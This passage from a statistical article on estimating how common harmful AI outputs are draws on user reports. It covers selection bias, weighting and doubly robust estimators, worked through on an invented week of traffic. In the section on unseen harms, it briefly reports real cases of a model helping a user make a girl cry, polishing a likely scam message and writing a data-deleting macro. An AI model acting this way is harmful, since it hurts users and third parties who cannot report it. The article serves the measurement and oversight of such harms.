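One remedy Wu describes is to sort the reports by estimated propensity, divide them into equal-sized groups, and weight each group by its share of the traffic. Wu advises having at least 30 units in each group, which may be enough for a common survey answer but is far too few for rare harms. Even if the developer divided its 19,000 reports into five groups, each would contain only about two harmful reports on average.

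### Why pooling the samples gives the wrong propensities

Pooling the reports with the random turns, training a classifier to tell them apart, and using its output as the propensity gives biased results. Chen and colleagues showed this and found the approach in several earlier papers on web surveys.

In the invented week, the pooled data contain 20,000 sensitive turns, half of them reports, and 99,000 ordinary turns, 9.1% of them reports. Treating 50% and 9.1% as propensities gives weights of 2 and 11, so an ordinary report counts 5.5 times as much as a sensitive one when it should count ten times as much. The estimate is 26 per 100,000 instead of 20.

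The classifier has estimated the chance that a turn in the pooled data is a report, which depends on how many random turns the developer chose to add. Users report the same turns in every row of this table, but the estimate changes:

| Random turns pooled with the reports | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 |

The error is much worse if the analyst divides by the known number of turns in the traffic instead of by the sum of the weights. With 100,000 random turns, the weighted count of harmful turns in the reports is only 31, and dividing by the 10,000,000 turns in the traffic gives 0.31 per 100,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels any error that multiplies every weight by the same factor. This is called the Hájek estimator, and *Correction for Participation Bias in Nonprobability Samples Using Multiple Reference Surveys* recommends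 it even when the population size is known.

In 2011 Richard Valliant and Jill Dever proposed a better form of pooling, which weights the random turns to represent the rest of the traffic. Wu notes that the propensities are still wrong unless the convenience sample is a simple random sample. But Dai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples*, point out that the bias is worst when a large share of the population takes part. Users in the invented week report only 0.19% of turns, so the weighted version gives 20.07 instead of 20, an error a developer could accept. Most of the error in unweighted pooling comes from leaving out the weights.

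Pooled data can also give correct propensities if the analyst models how the pooling happened. Leedy and Kim (2026), in *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random*, do this by building on a likelihood from earlier work. If $s_i$ is the known chance of drawing turn $i$ into the random sample, then the chance that a turn in the pooled data is a report is

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+s_i-\pi_i s_i}$$

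They choose the $\pi_i$ that best explain which pooled turns are reports. For sensitive turns, $s_i$ is 1% and reports make up about 50% of the pooled data, which implies that $\pi_i$ is also 1%. The method needs $s_i$ for every report as well as every random turn. Leedy and Kim warn that this may be unrealistic for complex surveys, but a developer who draws turns by a fixed rule can usually calculate $s_i$ from the logs.

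### Predicting the missing labels

In mass imputation, the analyst fits a model $m(x)$ for the chance that a turn with covariates $x$ is harmful. The model learns from the labelled reports, and the analyst then applies it to every turn in the random sample. The estimated prevalence is the weighted average of the predictions:

$$\hat\mu_{MI}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S} d_i\,\hat m(x_i)}{\sum_{i\in S} d_i}$$

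In the invented week, the model predicts that a sensitive turn has a 100 in 100,000 chance of being harmful and an ordinary one 11.1 in 100,000. The random sample contains 10,000 sensitive turns and 90,000 ordinary ones, so the model predicts 10 harmful turns from each topic, or 20 in 100,000 overall.

This approach doesn't require a model of who reports what. If selection is ignorable, a model fitted to the reports also applies to the traffic, which Wu calls transportability. The model still has to have the right form, and with 11 harmful reports the developer can't fit much more than one or two covariates. The propensity model is much easier to fit because all 19,000 reports contribute to it, harmful or not.

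The predictions can also come from matching instead of a regression. Douglas Rivers, who worked on web panels, proposed in 2007 giving each person in the random sample the answer of the most similar panel member. This method is unreliable for rare harms. In the invented week, ordinary turns outnumber ordinary reports by ten to one, so each report's label would be assigned to ten turns on average. The label of the single harmful ordinary report might be assigned to two turns or to thirty, depending on how many happen to resemble it.

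With model outputs, unlike surveys, the whole conversation can be used as a covariate. If the text alone determines the label, then turns with identical text have identical labels, and the equality that defines ignorable selection holds. But almost no turn in the traffic exactly matches a report, so the estimate depends on how well a classifier trained on the reports labels replies that look different. That classifier would have only 11 harmful examples to learn from, and it would make the same kinds of errors as any other judge.

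### Combining weights and predictions

A doubly robust estimator starts from the average prediction in the random sample and uses the reports to correct it:

$$\hat\mu_{DR}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S} d_i\,\hat m(x_i)}{\sum_{i\in S} d_i}+\frac{\sum_{i\in C}\{y_i-\hat m(x_i)\}/\hat\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in C}1/\hat\pi_i}$$

The second term is the weighted average of the outcome model's errors on the reports. *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, an introduction for ecologists, explains why only one of the two models, outcome or propensity, has to be correct. If the outcome model is correct, its errors average to zero and the first term is already correct. If it is wrong but the propensities are correct, the second term estimates the outcome model's average error across the population and removes it.

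For example, in the invented week, suppose the outcome model ignores topic and predicts 58 per 100,000 for every turn. The first term is then 58. With the correct weights of 100 and 1,000, the reports have a harm rate of 20, so the average error is $-38$ and the total is 20. Suppose instead that only the propensity model ignores topic, so all reports get the same weight. The outcome model's errors average zero among the reports, so the second term is zero and the first term is 20. The table shows each method's estimate per 100,000 when one or both models ignore topic.

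| Which model ignores topic | Propensity weighting | Mass imputation | Doubly robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Outcome model | 20 | 58 | 20 |
| Propensity model | 58 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The last row also gives the result if the developer never recorded the topic, because neither model could use it and combining them would correct nothing. Double robustness protects against a mistake in one of the models, but it can't make up for a missing covariate that affects both reporting and harm.

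Chen and colleagues tested the estimators in a simulation with the same structure. They generated a population of 20,000 units, each with four covariates and an outcome equal to 2 plus the sum of the covariates plus random noise. Units with higher covariates were more likely to enter the convenience sample, so its raw average was too high. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew about 500 units into the convenience sample and about 1,000 into the probability sample, which had covariates but no outcomes. To make a model wrong, they left out the fourth covariate.

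The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true mean, for the version in which the outcome had a correlation of 0.5 with the covariates' combined effect.

| Estimator | Both models right | Outcome model wrong | Propensity model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw average | 28.16 | 28.16 | 28.16 |
| Weights from simple pooling | 15.49 | 15.49 | 31.83 |
| Propensity weights from the pseudo-likelihood | −0.16 | −0.16 | 24.51 |
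| Mass imputation by regression | 0.09 | 24.50 | 0.09 |
| Doubly robust | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

Simple pooling removed less than half of the bias even with the right covariates, and with one missing it was worse than no adjustment. The correct version of propensity weighting had a bias of 24.5% when one covariate was missing, close to the raw average's 28%. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean in fewer than 4% of runs across the correlations tested, compared with 92% to 94% for the doubly robust intervals.

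In each column, at least one model had all four covariates. The simulation therefore supports using the doubly robust estimator when the analyst has the right covariates but is unsure of the models. It doesn't test what happens when the fourth covariate is unavailable.

### How much 11 harmful reports can support

In the favourable version of the invented week, all four methods recover the true rate of 20. The estimate is still very imprecise. If $W_h$ is topic $h$'s share of the traffic, $p_h$ its rate of harm and $n_h$ its number of reports, the standard error is approximately

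$$\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h}{n_h}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2\times 0.001}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.9^2\times 0.000111}{9{,}000}}$$

The standard error is about 10.5 per 100,000, so the usual 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate of 20, runs from just below zero to about 41.

About 91% of the variance comes from ordinary turns, which supplied only one of the 11 harmful reports. That one report accounts for half the estimate. With no such report that week, the estimate would have been 10, and with two it would have been 30.

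There is about a 37% chance that a week has no harmful ordinary reports, and the calculated standard error is misleading in those weeks too. The developer would see no harm in 9,000 ordinary reports and might conclude that the rate there is zero. It would then calculate a standard error of about 3.2 from the sensitive reports alone. The interval would be roughly 4 to 16, which is much narrower than before and excludes the true rate. A developer should therefore check how many harmful reports each group contains before trusting the interval, and should combine weeks if a group with a large share of the traffic has none.

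The developer needs more labelled reports, particularly on ordinary topics. A larger random sample would hardly help. With 100,000 random turns, uncertainty about the share of sensitive topics adds an error of less than 0.1 per 100,000. Even with 1,000 random turns, it adds only about 0.8, which is small compared with 10.5.

The calculation also treats reports as independent. If one user reports ten replies from the same conversation, the standard error will be too small, as it is for clustered turns in a random sample. Wu considers independence the least critical of the assumptions, because the pseudo-likelihood equations remain unbiased without it. A developer can allow for clustering by resampling users instead of reports when estimating the variance.

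Weighting doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so the example judge from the previous section would again produce an estimate of 68 when the true figure is 20, if its error rates were the same on both topics. But it would flag only about 19 of the 19,000 reports here, so people could check every flag.

The developer would need to label about 18,000 randomly sampled turns to get a standard error of 10.5. The 19,000 reports therefore give slightly less precision than the same number of random turns, even though their raw rate of harm is almost three times as high. Most of the extra harmful reports are on sensitive topics, where each report represents few turns. The random sample would also give this precision without assuming ignorable selection. If the developer is free to label its random sample, these methods are of little use unless it has far more labelled reports than the number of random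 turns it could label.

### Improvements since 2025

The R package *nonprobsvy* (Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz, 2025) makes these adjustments easy to run. It covers prediction, propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation. It accepts either population totals or a probability sample, and estimates variances by formula or by resampling.

Recent research has mostly tried to make the propensity model more flexible or more precise. Dai and colleagues keep the pseudo-likelihood of Chen and colleagues but replace the logistic regression with a neural network. The network can learn, for example, that users report very short and very long conversations more often than those in between, without the analyst specifying this in advance.

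Their simulation used the same population size, sample sizes and outcome as Chen and colleagues', but its selection rule included squares and products of the covariates, so a plain logistic regression was always the wrong model for selection. At the same correlation of 0.5, the ordinary doubly robust estimator was 24% too low on average when the outcome model also left out the fourth covariate. Propensity weighting alone was only 6% too low, so adding a second wrong model made the estimate worse. With the neural network, the doubly robust estimator's bias was 0.3%.

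The network had access to all four covariates, so the result shows that it can learn a complicated selection rule when given the right information. Dai and colleagues warn that the method still requires sufficiently rich covariates and positivity. Using the network would make no difference in the invented week, where the only covariate is topic, which has two values. It could help a developer with many continuous covariates and tens of thousands of reports.

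Leedy and Kim make the weights more efficient and then calibrate them. Their entropy calibration minimises $\sum_{i\in C} G(w_i)$, where $G$ is a convex function that penalises extreme weights. The weights must match the covariate totals, as in ordinary calibration, and also the total of a function of the estimated propensities. If the propensity model is correct, this second condition makes the weights approach $1/\pi_i$ as the samples grow. If the outcome is linear in the covariates, matching their totals is enough even if the propensity model is wrong, so the method is doubly robust.

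A simulation compared entropy calibration with Chen and colleagues' estimators in a population of 10,000, with 500 units in the random sample and about 1,000 in the convenience sample. When both models were correct, the new propensity weights reduced the typical error by 18%, from 0.154 to 0.126, while the two doubly robust estimators tied at 0.133. When the outcome followed a curve, entropy calibration was slightly better, with errors of 0.137 to 0.140 against 0.141 to 0.143. Only the propensity weights clearly improved. When the true selection rule was curved, the new weights were more biased than the older ones (−0.063 against 0.014), but their total error was still lower.

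For rare harms, these gains address only a small part of the problem. Better propensity estimates can't make up for having only one harmful report on ordinary topics. A better outcome model would also add little precision, because harm is so rare that even a strong risk factor predicts it poorly. In the invented week, sensitive turns are nine times as likely to be harmful, but the correlation between topic and harm is only about 0.02, compared with at least 0.3 between covariates and outcome in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

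Like the old methods, the new ones require ignorable selection. The developer can't test this assumption with these two samples, because that would require harm labels for turns that nobody reported. Wu suggests a partial check using a stand-in for harm that is available in both samples. A developer might use whether the AI refused the request. The developer would fit one statistical model of refusals to the reports and another to the random sample, using the same covariates in both. If the two fitted models differ sharply, either refusal should be among the covariates or the assumption is doubtful. If they agree, that is mildly reassuring, but users may react differently to harm than to refusals.

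No published study appears to have used any of these estimators to turn reports of harmful model outputs into an estimate of how common those outputs are. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies of random samples had no missing labels to fill in.

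## User reports: when selection depends on the harm itself

The four adjustment methods recovered the true rate in the invented week because selection was ignorable. Bailey (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, notes that the standard tools also assume ignorable selection. User reports usually violate this assumption because people report a reply for its content.

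### The selection ratio

Consider a group of turns with the same covariates, a share $\theta$ of which are harmful. Users report each harmless turn with probability $a$ and each harmful turn with probability $ka$. The selection ratio $k$ is how many times likelier users are to report a harmful turn than a harmless one in the same group. A share $ka\theta$ of the turns are both harmful and reported, and a share $a(1-\theta)$ are harmless and reported. The harmful share of the reports is therefore

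$$P(y=1\mid x,R=1)=\frac{ka\theta}{ka\theta+a(1-\theta)}=\frac{k\theta}{1+(k-1)\theta}$$

The reporting rate $a$ cancels, so the share is the same whether users report one harmless turn in a hundred or one in a million. If $k$ is 1, selection is ignorable and the share equals $\theta$. When harm is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the share is about $k\theta$.

Suppose $k$ is 20 in the invented week. Users still report 1% of harmless sensitive turns and 0.1% of harmless ordinary turns, but they now report 20% of harmful sensitive turns and 2% of harmful ordinary turns.

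| Topic | Turns in traffic | Harmless reports | Harmful reports | Harmful per 100,000 reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 1,000,000 | 9,990 | 200 | 1,963 |
| Ordinary | 9,000,000 | 8,999 | 20 | 222 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 18,989 | 220 | 1,145 |

The raw rate of 1,145 is 57 times the true prevalence of 20. Weighting the topics by their shares of traffic gives $0.1\times 1{,}963+0.9\times 222$, or 396 per 100,000. This removes the error from the mix of topics, a factor of 2.9, as it did when selection was ignorable, and leaves an error of a factor of almost 20, which is $k$.

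The usual 95% interval around this estimate runs from about 303 to 489, and the true value is eight standard errors below its centre. The estimate also looks more trustworthy than the correct one did, because it uses 220 harmful reports instead of 11 and its standard error is 12% of its value rather than about half. Pooling a year of such weeks would narrow the interval to about 383 to 409.

### Why better models don't help

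All the methods in the previous section give 396. For propensity weighting, the developer has 10,190 reports from 1,000,000 sensitive turns, so the estimated propensity is 1.02% and each report gets a weight of about 98. That propensity is the correct average for sensitive turns, but users reported 20% of the harmful ones, so those reports should have had a weight of 5. The 200 reports of harmful sensitive turns are therefore counted as about 19,600 harmful turns, when there were only 1,000.

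Mass imputation fails in a similar way. Among reported turns, 1,963 in 100,000 sensitive ones are harmful. The outcome model fits that rate and then applies it to a random sample where the true rate is 100 in 100,000.

The doubly robust estimator corrects the outcome model by its average error on the reports. That error is zero because the model fits the reports, so the estimate stays at 396. Both of the estimator's models assume $k=1$, as do the standard weighting and prediction methods reviewed in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026).

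A developer can't detect the problem by checking how well the models fit or whether different methods agree. The reports give roughly the product $k\theta$, so an estimate of 396 could come from a true prevalence of 396 with no selection on harm, 20 with a $k$ of 20, or nearly 800 with a $k$ of 0.5. Separating $k$ from $\theta$ requires outside information, such as harm labels for the random sample.

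### What 19,209 reports are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Let $f$ be the share of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and $\rho$ the correlation across the population between being in the sample and the outcome. Then

$$\bar y_{\text{sample}}-\bar y_{\text{population}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

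Meng calls the three terms data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty, and calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. The formula rearranges the definition of a correlation, so it holds however the sample arose, provided the recorded outcomes are correct. Under random sampling, $\rho$ is zero on average and shrinks as the population grows, but it can be larger when users decide what to report.

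Weighting changes two of the terms. The correlation is now between the outcome and the weighted inclusion, and good weights bring this correlation closer to zero. The quantity term becomes $\sqrt{(1-f+CV^2)/f}$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so uneven weights always increase this term. The table applies the unweighted and weighted versions to the invented week.

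| | Unweighted | Weighted by topic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data quality, $\rho$ | 0.0349 | 0.00883 |
| Data quantity | 22.8 | 30.1 |
| Problem difficulty, $\sigma$ | 0.0141 | 0.0141 |
| Error per 100,000 | 1,125 | 376 |
| Equivalent number of random turns | 1.6 | 14 |

A correlation of 0.035 is more substantial than it sounds because, as Meng warns, correlations with a rare outcome can't become very large. Even if the 19,209 reports had included all 2,000 harmful turns, the correlation would have been only 0.32.

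The last row is the effective sample size, the number of randomly sampled turns that would give the same mean squared error. For the unweighted average, it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

The same comparison works for weighted estimates, as in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). By this measure, the 19,209 reports give as much information about prevalence as 1.6 randomly sampled turns before weighting and 14 after.

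These figures are easy to misread when harm is rare. A random sample of 14 turns would almost always contain no harmful turns and give an estimate of zero, which is wrong by only 20 per 100,000. The estimate's mean squared error is large because one in several hundred such samples would contain a harmful turn and give an estimate of about 7%. Guessing zero without any data has the same mean squared error as a random sample of 5,000 turns, and is much closer to the truth than 396 per 100,000.

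A simpler version of the formula shows what the developer would need. Once weighting has corrected the topics, the remaining error is about $(k-1)\theta$, while the variance of a random sample of $n$ turns is about $\theta/n$. Setting the squared error equal to the variance gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{1}{(k-1)^2\,\theta}$$

With $k=20$ and $\theta$ at 20 per 100,000, this is 14. The formula doesn't include the number of reports because it ignores sampling error and gives the best that any number of reports can do. If traffic grew tenfold and users behaved the same way, the developer would have 192,090 reports with the same information about prevalence as 14 random turns. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

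According to the formula, even an unlimited number of user reports could match 100,000 labelled random turns only if $k$ were between about 0.78 and 1.22, which means users would have to report harmful turns at nearly the same rate as harmless ones.

Disease testing has the same problem, since people who feel ill are more likely to get tested. *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts* (Dempsey, 2020) considers the 95,879 COVID-19 tests that Indiana carried out in five days of April 2020, when about 1.8% of residents were infected. If infected people were 1.5 times as likely to get tested, the tests were about as accurate as 168 random ones, after allowing for test errors. With the same ratio, reports of harmful outputs would be about as accurate as 20,000 random turns. The relative error is roughly 50% in both cases, but harm in the invented week is about 90 times rarer than infection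 was in Indiana, so a random sample must be much larger to do better.

### Harmful answers that users like

$k$ may be above 1 because people complain about bad replies, or below 1 because users welcome a harmful answer, perhaps one they asked for, or fail to notice anything wrong. The table shows how the estimate in the invented week depends on $k$, holding the reporting rates for harmless turns fixed.

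| Selection ratio $k$ | Expected harmful reports | Weighted estimate per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 40 |
| 5 | 55 | 100 |
| 20 | 220 | 396 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,899 |

An underestimate may do more damage than an overestimate, because it gives the developer no reason to investigate.

The most useful evidence comes from the January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, who used the same classifiers on two sets of Claude conversations. One was the random sample described earlier. The other contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the random sample:

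| What the conversation could distort | Moderate, per 100,000 | Severe, per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beliefs about reality | 410 | 76 |
| Value judgments | 480 | 48 |
| Actions | 880 | 17 |

Between 0.9% and 1.9% of conversations in the random sample had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, depending on how much the kinds overlap. Among rated conversations, the share rose over the year but stayed below 10%. These problems could therefore be up to about eleven times as common in rated conversations as in the random sample, but they may not be more common at all, since 10% is only an upper limit.

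Any difference between the two sets would also reflect a different mix of topics as well as selection on harm. In the random sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of usage. Anthropic expects the rated conversations to over-represent notably helpful and notably bad ones, because people tend to rate those.

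As the first section mentioned, problematic conversations drew thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. That rate covers only conversations that users chose to rate, so it does not give $k$ directly, but it matters for a developer who treats thumbs-down as reports. Suppose 80% of all ratings are thumbs-up, but 90% of ratings for harmful conversations are. A rating on a harmful conversation is then half as likely to be a thumbs-down (10% instead of 20%). If users rate harmful conversations as often as others, $k$ for thumbs-down is about 0.5. If they rate them four times as often, $k$ is about 2.

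Users' opinions can also change after they act on what the model told them. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which users seemed to have done so. When users had acted on the model's value judgments or sent messages it had written for them, thumbs-up rates fell substantially below the baseline, and many users expressed regret. When users had adopted false beliefs, the rates remained above the baseline, and most users still held those beliefs. So $k$ may be below 1 on the day a harm occurs and above 1 a week later, but only if the user realises what happened and returns to the conversation to say so.

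If $k$ differs between harms, user reports can rank them in the wrong order. Williams and colleagues found 13.7 violent and 110.2 sexual violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. Suppose that users are 20 times as likely to report a violent reply as a harmless one, but only half as likely to report a sexual reply, because they usually requested it. Reports weighted to match the traffic would then give estimates of about 273 for violence and 55 for sexual content. A developer who set priorities from these estimates would work on violence first, even though it is the rarer problem.

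In social media data from Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence in random samples correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They point out that many harms are under-reported and that some users don't report content they were looking for. If people reported every kind of violation at the same rate, confirmed reports would track exposure, apart from chance variation. But chance may explain part of the weak correlation, since Dobi and colleagues also note that rare categories produce too few reports to measure reliably.

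### Trends in reports

Reports might still be useful for tracking changes over time, because a constant $k$ nearly cancels when the developer compares two weeks. If true prevalence in the invented week rises by half on both topics, from 20 to 30, the weighted estimate rises by 49%, from 396 to 591. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that a large Facebook-based survey measured weekly changes in the vaccination rate far better than the rate itself.

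The selection ratio $k$ can change without any visible sign. Suppose the model stays just as harmful but gets better at ordinary tasks, so users report a third fewer harmless turns. The ratio then rises from 20 to 30, and the weighted estimate again rises to 591. Counting harmful reports per million turns of traffic would reveal the difference, because the count would rise from 220 to 330 if the model had become more harmful but stay at 220 if users were just complaining less about other things. But this count also fails if users become more willing to report harm, for example because of a news story.

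Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when the share of their rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially after May 2025. They could not identify the cause, but one explanation they consider is that better models drew less feedback about basic failures, leaving a larger share for everything else. High-risk topics became more common among the rated conversations, but the share with moderate or severe potential also rose within those topics. Weighting by topic would therefore have removed only part of the increase, and could not have shown whether the rest came from the model or from a change in who gave feedback.

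### Harms nobody sees

Positivity fails when a harmful turn has no chance of being reported. This happens when nobody reads the output, as when an AI agent works overnight and another program uses its results. Suppose that 1,000,000 of the ordinary turns in the invented week go unread and contain 500 of the 1,000 harmful ordinary turns. Even if $k$ is 1 for everything users do read, the weighted estimate is 15.6 per 100,000 instead of 20, and it would stay at 15.6 if the agent's work became ten times as harmful.

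If the developer records which turns came from unattended agents, it can see from the random sample that these turns make up a tenth of traffic, yet none of them have reports. Weighting can't fix this, because there are no reports from that group to give more weight to. But the developer can exclude the group and say that the estimate doesn't cover it. Without this record, the ordinary reports appear to represent all ordinary turns, and the developer can't tell that a group is missing.

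Users may also read a harmful reply without recognising the harm. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026, OpenAI) reports that AI judges examined conversations in which the user's mood worsened and found some failures that seemed imperceptible to the user. A user who can't see that a reply is harmful will probably report it at the same rate as a harmless one. These turns therefore have a $k$ of about 1, and a judge that labels every report in full will count them correctly, but human reviewers who check only what the user complained about will miss them.

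If users recognise half of the harmful turns on each topic and are 20 times as likely to report those, the average $k$ is 10.5 and the weighted estimate is about 209. A reader could not tell from this estimate that recognised harms appear at 20 times their true rate while unrecognised ones appear at about the right rate. Recognised harms would make up 95% of the harmful turns in the reports, compared with half of those in actual traffic.

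Some harms affect people outside the conversation, who have no report button. In one of Sheahan's examples, the model repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. In another, it polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The judges found that message only because it expressed distress, which they took to be the user's. Other harms become visible only later, as when a user asked for a spreadsheet macro, ran it, and then discovered that it had deleted all their data. A report may therefore come turns or weeks after the harmful reply, or not at all.

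### Covariates that could bring the ratio nearer to 1

Adding covariates helps if they explain why users report harmful turns more often. Suppose people in long, emotional conversations report more turns, harmful or not, and the model is also more often harmful in those conversations. Part of $k$ then comes from comparing different kinds of conversation, and adjusting for length and emotional tone would remove that part. Covariates can't remove the part that comes from users reacting to the harm itself.

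User sentiment is a promising covariate. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's sentiment worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Harmful turns are then at most about twice as likely as harmless ones to occur in such conversations. Even if every report came from these conversations, sentiment alone would make users only about twice as likely to report harmful turns as harmless ones. By this rough calculation, adding sentiment to the covariates can reduce $k$ from 20 to about 10 at best, and the weighted estimate from 396 to about 199.

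By the same reasoning, any covariate that accounts for a selection ratio of 20 must have some value that is at least 20 times as common among harmful turns as among harmless ones. Product, language and conversation length are unlikely to come close. Whether the user asked for the harmful content is a better candidate, because it separates people who welcome a harmful reply from those who object to it. But within each group, users may still report harmful and harmless turns at different rates.

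Weighting by a covariate that predicts reporting but is unrelated to harm can make the estimate less accurate. If some users report far more often than others but are no more likely to receive harmful replies, weighting by user leaves $k$ unchanged and makes the weights more uneven. This increases the quantity term in Meng's formula but may not reduce the correlation. Dempsey derives the same result for COVID-19 tests and shows that weights increase the error if they don't improve data quality.

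A judge's flag would easily meet the requirement. The example judge from the second section flags 90% of harmful turns and 0.05% of harmless ones, a ratio of 1,800. If the developer runs it on both the random sample and the reports, uses the flag as a covariate alongside topic, and has people label the reports, the weighted estimate falls from 396 to about 97. Users may still be 20 times as likely to report a flagged turn when it is harmful, but so many flagged turns are already harmful that this selection can't inflate the harmful share by much.

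The estimate is still almost five times too high, and it required running the judge on the random sample. A developer who has done that can correct the judge's count for its errors, as the second section described. If the error rates are accurate, the corrected count is 20, and calculating it doesn't require the reports.

### Finding harm and counting it

A high selection ratio makes reports good for finding harmful outputs. In the invented week, a reviewer reads about 87 reports to find one harmful turn, compared with 5,000 turns from the random sample. Reports are therefore 57 times as efficient, but the same enrichment makes their raw rate overstate the prevalence by a factor of 57.

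The judge's false positives are also hard to notice in user reports, as they are in any validation set with a high proportion of harmful turns. On the 19,209 reports, 95% of the example judge's flags would be correct, and its errors would raise the weighted estimate only from 396 to 406.

Changes that make reports more useful for finding harmful turns tend to make them less useful for estimating how often harm occurs, and vice versa. A button labelled "report harmful content", with a form that discourages other complaints, would raise $k$ and save reviewers time. A prompt asking users to rate randomly chosen replies would probably lower $k$, because people with nothing to complain about would answer too, but reviewers would have to read many more ratings to find each harmful turn.

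## How well these adjustments have worked in surveys

Survey researchers can sometimes check an adjusted sample against the true answer, using government statistics or an election result. In most of these tests, weighting reduced the error, but most of it remained.

### Seven methods and 24 known answers

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used more than 30,000 interviews that the Pew Research Center collected through three opt-in panel companies in June and July 2016. They compared the answers to 24 questions, on topics from voting to smoking, with benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. They drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 interviews and adjusted each in seven ways: raking, propensity weighting, matching, and four combinations of these. Matching keeps the panel members who most resemble a random sample of the population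 and discards the rest.

They ran each method with two sets of covariates. The first contained only demographics: age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. The second added party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person identified as an evangelical Christian. The table gives the average bias across the 24 questions, in percentage points.

| Method | Interviews | Demographics only | Demographics and politics |
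|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adjustment | any | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Raking | 2,000 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Raking | 8,000 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 2,000 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Propensity weighting | 8,000 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 2,000 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Matching | 8,000 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

No combination of methods got the bias below 6 points, so even the best adjustment removed only about 30% of it. The political covariates reduced the bias by 1.4 points on average, while no elaborate method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Larger samples mostly reduced the margin of error rather than the bias. With raking on both sets of covariates, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3 points.

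The methods lacked covariates that captured how panel members differ from everyone else. The pooling mistake described earlier doesn't explain these results. Mercer and colleagues pooled the panel with population data, but they weighted each interview by the chance that it came from the population divided by the chance that it came from the panel. In the invented week, that ratio gives the correct weights of 1 and 10.

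The bias also varied widely between questions. Half of them had an average bias below 4 points before any weighting, but the panels overstated voting in 2014 by 32 points and volunteering by 29. People who join survey panels are apparently also more likely to take part in other activities. The political covariates helped most here, probably because voter registration is closely tied to voting, but the best adjustments still overstated voting in 2014 by 17 points. Some of the remaining error may come from people who said they had voted when they hadn't.

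Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. Panel members were poorer than the public but better educated. Giving less weight to better-educated members corrected the education mix but made the sample look even poorer.

The same thing could happen with user reports. Suppose users in the invented week report harmful turns only 0.35 times as often as harmless ones on the same topic. The excess of sensitive topics raises the raw rate about as much as the under-reporting lowers it, so the raw rate is 20 per 100,000, which is correct by coincidence. Weighting by topic corrects for the excess of sensitive topics but not for the under-reporting, so the weighted rate is 7 per 100,000.

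### The dispute over vaccination surveys

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the official share of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The official counts were a rare benchmark that changed from week to week. By mid-May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated the share by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by about 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

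In April 2021, the Facebook survey's weekly estimate of vaccination was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its weights covered age and gender but not education or race. Those omissions can't fully explain the error, because the Household Pulse weighted on both and still overstated vaccination by more than 10 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, it overstated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period.

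The poll's advantage came mostly from recruitment. Ipsos invites people by post from a list of nearly all US addresses, and gives tablets and internet access to those who have none. The two large surveys also started from random draws, but the Census Bureau could only contact households for which it had a phone number or email address, and Facebook could only invite its own users. People could decline to take part in any of the three. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Yang and colleagues found that a telephone survey of about 2,700 people in India overstated vaccination by 14 points on average, though the Facebook survey there was off by 37.

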